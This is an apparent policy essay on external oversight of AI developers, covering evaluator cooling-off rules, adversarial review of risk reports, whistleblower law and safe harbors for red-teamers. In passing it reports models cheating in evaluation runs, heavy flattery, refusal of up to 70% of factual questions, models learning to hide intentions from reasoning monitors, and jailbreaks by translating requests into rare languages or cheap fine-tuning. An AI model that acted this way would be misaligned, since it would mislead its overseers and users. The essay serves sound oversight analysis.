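Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they regulated, PBS reports. A similar ban in AI would conflict with how governments hope to recruit. Michael Kratsios told Congress that he wants the American centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. Few specialists would spend two years in government if doing so permanently barred them from the best-paid jobs in their field.

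Bank regulators already struggle to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The best educated tended to leave sooner. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that restricting moves between regulators and banks could make retention worse.

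Kalmenovitz and colleagues use a model to estimate that removing the federal restriction would increase recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%, which suggests that a short ban deters few recruits. Drexel LeBow, describing what appears to be another version of the paper, reports that tighter rules would reduce the supply of recruits by 0.14%. But these are averages for the whole federal government, and few federal employees could raise their pay as much by leaving as an AI specialist could.

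A short cooling-off period leaves much of the financial incentive to join industry in place. Suppose an evaluator could earn an extra $300,000 a year at an AI company for five years. A one-year wait that removes the first year's gain would reduce the total from $1.5 million to $1.2 million. *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions*, a theoretical paper, proposes combining higher public pay with a cooling-off period, so that neither has to offset an industry offer alone.

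Banning former company staff from oversight altogether would be worse if their replacements couldn't judge the evidence. Kubic and colleagues' result gives a rough way to compare former staff with their replacements. If a former employee is 30% less likely to catch an old employer's faults, a replacement without ties to the company does better only if they are more than 70% as good at finding faults as the former employee would be without the tie. Someone who has never worked with large models may not reach that level. The 30% comes from accounting, so the threshold for AI could be quite different.

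Governments could make a real ban on joining AI companies easier to accept by paying evaluators during the cooling-off period. An evaluator who served for two years and then took a year of paid leave would cost three years' salary for two years of work. AI also changes so quickly that their skills could be out of date after a year away. Paid leave therefore seems most useful for the few people who lead assessments or can stop a release.

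Long public careers would weaken the hope of an industry job, even without a ban on taking one. But career regulators have incentive problems of their own and can lose touch with current practice, as NACD's *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door Between the SEC and Public Accounting* argues about auditing. It also warns that retired partners, if hired, may have left before important new tools arrived. An AI institute could have permanent staff decide what to test and approve the conclusions, while specialists on short tours run the tests.

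For most of those specialists, long recusal from their former employer's cases and a ban on job talks with any company they are assessing seem better than a long exit ban. Oversight bodies should also publish where their evaluators go next, so that researchers can check whether the evaluators went easier on companies that later hired them.

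## Review bodies charged with finding faults

Cooling-off rules can weaken an evaluator's hope of a job at the developer, but they don't change what the evaluator expects to find. If every reviewer assumes that a new model is about as safe as the last one, they may all accept weak evidence. Adversarial review addresses this common cause of failure by assigning a body to show that a particular safety conclusion is wrong.

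An expert giving an ordinary second opinion can agree with the first without looking hard for flaws. Red-teamers attack the model itself, for example by tricking it into giving dangerous advice, while adversarial reviewers attack the argument that the model is safe, including the choice of tests. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a conclusion, whatever they believe. Banks expect their model validators to provide "effective challenge", which is close to adversarial review, but validators have to reach a balanced judgement of a model, not only build the case against it.

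### Real and assigned dissent

Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues suggest that a company would benefit less from telling one employee to argue that the model is dangerous than from real disagreement.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written beforehand. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award. When the third dissented, participants learned either that the dissenter meant it or that the dissenter was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated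 original ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied whether participants knew the advocate's real opinion, and measured the number and quality of the participants' solutions. The sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people who truly disagree stimulate others to think for themselves, and that even a mistaken dissenter helps by breaking the majority's unanimity.

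An experiment with 201 employees and managers supports the same conclusion. Groups whose members really disagreed were better at avoiding a one-sided search for information than groups that used a devil's advocate.

Assigned dissent may still be better than nothing. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated a plan against a counter-plan, but they took longer. Both methods assign people their positions, so the result doesn't show how either compares with real disagreement.

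None of these experiments measured whether dissent helps experts find a hidden fault. A professional reviewer with months of access could discover new evidence, which Nemeth's scripted dissenters could not. The results are a reason to include some reviewers who sincerely doubt the developer's conclusion. But a sincere dissenter can make others think harder and still be wrong, which is dangerous if governments act on the dissenter's claims.

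### Team B and the weapons laboratories

In 1976 the CIA let outside experts challenge its annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Two years earlier, Albert Wohlstetter, a professor at the University of Chicago, had accused the agency of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployment. William Colby, an earlier CIA director, had refused to allow such a review. According to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, he doubted that an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than the intelligence agencies could.

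The best-known of the outside panels, usually called Team B, studied Soviet aims. Its report, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), describes its mandate as deciding whether "a good case could be made" that those aims were more ambitious than the CIA thought. The panel did not have to make the opposite case, and its members were unlikely to do so unprompted. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes the membership as hardline, and a 1993 article quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* describes every member that way.

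Team B predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as it actually had. The team also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of the period, later concluded that nearly all of the team's criticisms of the CIA were wrong.

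By then the false alarm had already influenced American policy. The 1993 article calls the team's reports the intellectual foundation of the arms build-up that began in the late 1970s. When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the episode, it examined both sides' procedures but did not try to judge whose estimates were right.

The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, which design America's nuclear weapons, challenge each other's work. Each is responsible for particular warheads, and its director must assess every year whether they are still safe and reliable. A 2002 law requires the director to use "red teams", which include experts from other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. Each laboratory also assesses the other's warheads using its own computer codes.

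| | Team B | Los Alamos and Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Outsiders with similar hawkish views | Weapon designers from a rival laboratory |
| Access | The data behind the CIA's estimate | The weapon's design and test data |
| Own analysis | A new interpretation of the same data, within months | Separate calculations with separate codes |
| Check against outcomes | Years after the team had disbanded | Nuclear tests until 1992, and other experiments since |

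Team B could also see secret data, so access doesn't explain the difference. Selection and accountability seem more important. A Livermore designer who raises a groundless objection has to defend it to people who can redo the calculation and who will review Livermore's own weapons in turn. Team B's members never had to defend their claims to the CIA's analysts under those conditions.

The laboratories still share some causes of failure. They depend on the same government department for money and on the same records of past explosions, and the University of California helps to run both. Most of their reviews are secret, so outsiders can't count the faults each has found in the other's work.

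### What reviewers have found at AI companies

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with serious crimes, including making biological weapons. It also found excessive flattery in most of both companies' models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed operators' instructions well but resisted manipulation less well than OpenAI's reasoning models on some tests. The two Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

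It is unclear how much of this was new to the developers. OpenAI, for example, had already withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that April. The models were on the market before the exercise, and neither company withdrew one because of it. The exercise was closer to red-teaming than to adversarial review, because neither company had to attack the other's argument for releasing a model.

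METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to adversarial review. In a risk report, a developer argues that its models pose an acceptably low risk of catastrophe. The report resembles a safety case, the structured argument engineers use to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them, and monitors that read its reasoning would miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the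 final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR agreed throughout that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and identified minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In METR's time-horizon tests, the model cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. METR also objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible.

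METR (2026) was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that models no more capable than Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the changes METR expected Anthropic to make did not persuade it that the report supported the conclusion.

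Reviewers outside METR have had less evidence to work with. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* used only public evidence to examine Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. It found that the claim relied on a small number of experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also estimated that human participants in one test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. It too agreed with Anthropic overall.

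None of these four reviews overturned the developer's main conclusion. Those conclusions may have been right, and the reviews still improved the arguments for them. But METR twice relied on Opus 4.6 having been in public use without a known disaster. Every other oversight body has the same evidence, so relying on it does not make METR's review more independent, and a few weeks without a disaster is weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

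A reviewer can also miss problems outside the argument under review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026 that involved about 50,000 people with access through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 risk report. METR's three reviews dealt with sabotage and automated research, so they gave METR no reason to check those filters.

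### A workable mandate

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews the company's risk reports. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in 2025 the company largely agreed with the reviews by that team and METR, but did not endorse every concern they raised. An outside body doing the same job would need a permanent mandate; so far, outside reviews have mostly happened when Anthropic wanted them.

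Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires an outside review only if a risk report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the capability threshold a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has also had the power to demand a review, and reviewers have needed its approval. The Next Web found that the Trust had not demanded a review by the time of the August risk report, although a Claude model had reviewed the draft. That model may well share the blind spots of the Claude models the report covers.

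A stronger mandate would give reviewers the same access as the people who wrote the report and let them interview staff privately. In its policy, Anthropic promises outside reviewers a nearly complete report, but says only that it expects to spend some time answering their questions. In 2025, METR managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers.

Reviewers should also be free to publish dissent. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, though it didn't. Anthropic's policy is better on this point because it lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them.

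The policy's section on external review does not require Anthropic to answer the reviewers. The timing is also a problem, because reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. A better rule would require written objections and replies like those banks use, and whoever approves a release would have to reply before the release goes ahead.

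Finally, reviewers should gain from finding real faults and lose something for raising false alarms. Suppose a neutral panel pays $100,000 for each fault it confirms and deducts $25,000 for each objection it refutes. A reviewer who cares only about money will report any suspected fault with more than a 20% chance of being real. With a smaller deduction, reviewers would miss fewer faults but raise more doubtful objections. The reward should rise with the severity of the fault, or reviewers will spend their time on minor errors. The panel should deduct nothing for a serious concern that nobody can yet confirm or refute.

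### Ritual, doubt and rivalry

Adversarial review can become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod that left many hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser, QinetiQ, had endorsed the work. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that QinetiQ had not properly read BAE's reports. It also found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for over 30 years.

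An AI company could guard against this by planting a few errors, such as a miscounted survey, in the draft it gives reviewers and checking whether they notice. It could also publish how often an objection has changed a decision. If none has after many reviews, either the company's reports are unusually good or the reviews aren't working, and the planted errors would help show which.

People whose job is to find faults may also manufacture doubt. Suppose 50 of 1,000 safety conclusions are wrong. A reviewer who objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the sound ones will raise 40 correct objections and 190 mistaken ones. Only 17% of the objections will be right, and managers may learn to ignore them all. Requiring reviewers to say what evidence would settle each objection should help. Team B's suspicion about submarine detection would not have met this requirement, because the team treated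 the absence of evidence as compatible with a secret system.

Commercial rivals are attractive reviewers because they have expertise, their own tools and a motive to find faults. But that motive could also lead them to exaggerate, and they could learn trade secrets. They might also go easy on each other, since each knows its own models will be reviewed next. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of use, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. This happened shortly before the two companies published their tests of each other's models.

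Unlike Los Alamos and Livermore, which compete for prestige and new designs, AI companies can take each other's customers, so a neutral body should confirm any fault that a rival reports. Rivals also seem better suited to attacking models already on the market than to reading the risk report for an unreleased one.

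## Whistleblowers as a separate source of evidence

Adversarial reviewers can only challenge the evidence they have. If a company doesn't mention that it dropped an alarming test or switched off a safeguard, its reviewers may never think to ask. An employee who worked on the test may know what the company left out. Tests of the model can't reveal the omission, because people at the company made that decision.

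Whistleblowers could make a large difference even if few employees speak up. In the first section's common-shock example, a common cause makes every reviewer miss 10% of faults, and two reviewers both miss 11.1% in total. Suppose the common cause is that the company withholds evidence. If insiders expose a quarter of the faults it hides, the share of faults missed falls to 8.6%. Adding a third reviewer with the same incomplete evidence instead would lower it only to 10.1%.

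### Four things a whistleblower needs

The first is protection from retaliation, which means that the company can't lawfully fire, sue or otherwise punish the person. Protection has to cover money as well as jobs. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never done so and dropped the terms. The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

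A whistleblower also needs a secure channel. An anonymous letter hides the sender, but the recipient can't ask questions. A good channel lets the two exchange messages without the employer finding out.

Whoever receives a whistleblower's report has to understand it and be able to act on it. From 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the SEC that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were impossible. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received more than enough information to uncover the fraud, which continued until December 2008.

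Finally, a reward can compensate people for risking their careers. Rewards are the most disputed of the four, but there is some evidence that they work.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, from 1996 to 2004. They found the cases through shareholders' class-action lawsuits. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. No group exposed as much as a fifth, which is an argument for having several kinds of overseer.

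In 82% of the cases in which the employee's name was public, the employee said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of blowing the whistle.

Employees came forward more often where they could earn a reward. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

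Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in other ways too. The study also covers only frauds that somebody eventually exposed. Fraud is illegal and leaves financial records, while an employee at an AI company may be reporting a lawful risk that experts disagree about.

### The SEC's awards

Since 2011 the SEC has run its own reward programme. A whistleblower whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, and can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) estimates that the programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the companies most exposed to it.

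The SEC's whistleblower programme also attracts many weak tips. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It awarded about $255 million to 47 people that year. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate for the year's tips, because cases take years and a tip can be useful without earning an award. Still, a new AI whistleblower programme should expect to spend much of its time on reports that turn out not to be useful.

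Copying the SEC's formula would not work well for AI in California. The state's main frontier AI law, SB 53, has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower's 10% to 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation. That might not tempt an engineer with valuable stock in the company. A dangerous but lawful practice would produce no fine, so the whistleblower would get nothing. A public fund that paid according to how serious the danger was would avoid both problems, but someone would have to judge how much harm a disaster would have caused when it never happened.

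### What the laws cover

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. US senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. New York and Illinois, which have passed frontier AI laws, also have general whistleblower laws that could apply to AI companies.

| Measure | Who it covers | Which disclosures | To whom |
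|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, or colleagues with similar duties who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, job applicants, the self-employed, and contractors' staff | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies; the public in limited cases |
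| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with authority to act |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
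| Illinois's general law | Employees | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | The employer or a government agency |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and inform their directors and officers at least once a quarter. This should stop a middle manager from burying a concern, but it won't help if the directors already know of the problem and accept it. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports that reach the state.

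The EU's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can reply through an encrypted inbox. The office is part of the Commission, which can now demand access to a model and fine its developer. But an engineer in San Francisco who used the tool might have no clear legal protection. EU law probably wouldn't stop an American company from dismissing them, and SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office among its recipients.

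None of these measures offers a reward.

### A contractor with a lawful concern

The 2024 open letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are too narrow for AI because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated. For example, a contractor at a Californian developer might notice that nobody watches the company's most capable agents at night and tell an outside evaluator. No law forbids leaving the agents unwatched, and the company's published safety plan doesn't mention it.

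SB 53 would not protect the contractor, because it covers only employees and doesn't list private evaluators as recipients of protected reports. Even an employee would have to connect the practice to a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

The European directive would cover a contractor in Europe. Its reference to acts that defeat a law's purpose might also cover the lawful practice, though few contractors would risk their income on that interpretation. The federal bill and New York's law could each cover both the contractor and the danger being reported. But none of these measures protects a report made to a private evaluator.

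The contractor would be safer going to an official, who could then ask an evaluator for help. Legislators could also add approved evaluators to the list of recipients. The 2024 letter came close to this proposal with its request that companies provide an anonymous route to an independent expert organisation. An evaluator that depends on the developer's fees would be a poor choice. Embedded assessors do not solve the problem either, because OpenAI restricts their contact with staff.

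### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and had complained internally that METR might not get enough access. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

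Balesni discussed that proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed company secrets from the document he shared.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

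OpenAI said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers published a letter disputing this, and on 9 October OpenAI added that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

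Two of the researchers said OpenAI had objected to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that the company told him only verbally, and without details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denied the accusation and called the firing "pretextual" in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

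Wang gave a different account of her own case. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says she had received that access for recruitment work and later asked the company to remove it. She said she opened a confidential message by accident and soon told the executive. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

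OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or which policies they broke. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. Nobody has publicly identified that article's source. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule and OpenAI enforced it more strictly because they were critics.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for its silence, but considers suspicion reasonable given the company's record. OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

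Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders, because staff who don't know what the offence was can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns, although this is second-hand. If he is right, one management decision has become a common cause of misses by making many possible whistleblowers less likely to speak. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut ties with METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November.

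SB 53 doesn't protect the researchers' conversations with METR or Greenblatt, but it could protect their warnings to their managers about a catastrophic risk. If they sued and showed that such warnings had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A court case might therefore reveal more than the public statements have.

### Secrets, selective leaks and false reports

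Companies have good reason to keep some information from outsiders, since the design of a new model may be worth billions and details of its safeguards could help an attacker. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law. The European directive also protects people who disclose trade secrets in a proper report. A law for AI could extend the American immunity to reports of serious dangers that are still lawful, while still letting companies punish people who give secrets to competitors.

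Clear rules for everyday contact would help too. The fired researchers asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, according to the Journal, employees are simply told to share information except in listed categories, which include model architectures, the internal designs of models. That exclusion is understandable, but it would cover much of what Balesni and Korbak were worried about, so staff would still need a confidential route to a regulator for the excluded subjects.

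A whistleblower can choose evidence as selectively as a company does. An employee who passes on one alarming email may omit the reply that explained it. If the AI Office, an evaluator and a newspaper all receive the same email, their three warnings depend on one person's selection. Recipients should therefore demand the surrounding records and hear the company's reply before reaching a finding. As soon as a credible report arrives, regulators could also order the company to preserve its logs, without revealing who sent the report.

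Some reports will be false. The law usually protects people who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they were mistaken. The European directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods, and the SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards. Harsher penalties might also deter employees who are right but can't prove it.

Ordinary sorting can probably deal with most weak tips. Without its two most prolific senders, the SEC would have had about 11,000 tips to read in 2024. At two hours each, reading them would take about 13 full-time staff. An AI regulator would probably get far fewer tips, but it would need some readers who understand how companies train and monitor models.

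## Legal protection and data access for outside researchers

Outsiders who look for dangers in an AI product, such as academics, journalists and hobbyists, may lose their accounts with the developer and, less often, face a lawsuit. They work without an invitation, so they can ask questions that no company or government has commissioned and publish without the developer's approval, much like the university team whose road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

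Outside researchers can find unexpected weaknesses. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu. When they tried several languages for each request, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave usable answers to 79% of the requests, although it refused nearly all of them in English. Another academic team removed most of GPT-3.5's safeguards by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI may already have known of either weakness, but its customers did not.

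### What stops outside researchers

Testing a safeguard usually means trying to make a model do something its developer forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work. A company could close a researcher's account, often without giving a reason, or sue. The paper also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

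Midjourney suspended accounts most often. The artist Reid Southen showed that its images sometimes closely copied scenes from films, and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning. Replacing an account was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, and the lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars.

Fear of suspension also affects what researchers study and share. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder attacks or shared their findings only with friends. Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run on their own computers, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Many outsiders could therefore miss the same faults in other companies' products, because few were looking there. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway,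 so it can't be used to estimate how many others gave up.

Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and many violations are also crimes. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which include software. How either law applies to a cleverly worded prompt has been uncertain. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to have claims dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its products to get the evidence.

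### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, in which the company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

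A technical safe harbor would protect the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts closed by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research because the results might harm its interests. Researchers need a legal safe harbor as well, because closing an account and suing are separate actions, and a company can take either one alone.

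In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. They would not be allowed to damage systems or deliberately collect other people's data.

These promises depend heavily on who decides whether someone acted in good faith. In March 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so researchers depended on the goodwill of the company they might embarrass. Longpre and colleagues wanted to end this "sole discretion". The table compares the two companies' commitments with the protections that American public bodies offer.

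| Protection | What it prevents | Who judges the researcher's conduct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbor | A lawsuit by the developer | A court, if the developer gives up sole discretion | Suspension, criminal charges, lawsuits by others |
| Technical safe harbor | Suspension, or a suspension without appeal | An independent reviewer, before or after the research | Lawsuits and criminal charges |
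| US Justice Department policy of 2022 | Federal charges under the computer-misuse law | Federal prosecutors | State charges, lawsuits, suspension |
| Copyright exemption | Liability for bypassing a technical lock | A court | Breach of contract, suspension |

A company cannot exempt researchers from criminal law. In some countries, it is illegal to generate certain images even to test whether a model will produce them, so Longpre and colleagues asked governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection.

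### What developers have offered

Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers in early 2024 and found that most of their safe harbors covered only traditional security flaws, such as ways into other people's accounts, and not attempts to get a model to produce hate speech or weapons advice. OpenAI widened its protection to include academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, though the limits were still somewhat unclear. The researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

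On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a safe harbor for AI research with standard wording that companies can adopt, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or provoke unintended outputs, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith research as authorised, not take legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from their usual rules, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work, CyberScoop reports.

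HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research improves on terms that cover only security research. But companies choose whether to adopt it, and they can adopt HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research without the one for AI. An exemption from the terms of service should make suspension less likely, but if an automated filter closes a researcher's account, someone still needs to reopen it.

Some developers also pay for reports of unsafe behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent on ten questions. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. It is reasonable to keep a working prompt secret, but it means other overseers learn of the fault only if OpenAI tells them. OpenAI also chose what to test, and much of the value of uninvited research comes from researchers choosing that themselves.

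### The Copyright Office's decision

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the head of the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption for research on AI "trustworthiness", including whether models produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing material. They argued that section 1201 stopped them from bypassing safeguards such as account checks.

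Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) argued that the large number of people who had signed an open letter asking for protection showed that a chilling effect was highly likely. Opponents replied that the exemption was too broad, that the petitioners had not shown which locks they needed to bypass, and that it was too early to make law for such new technology.

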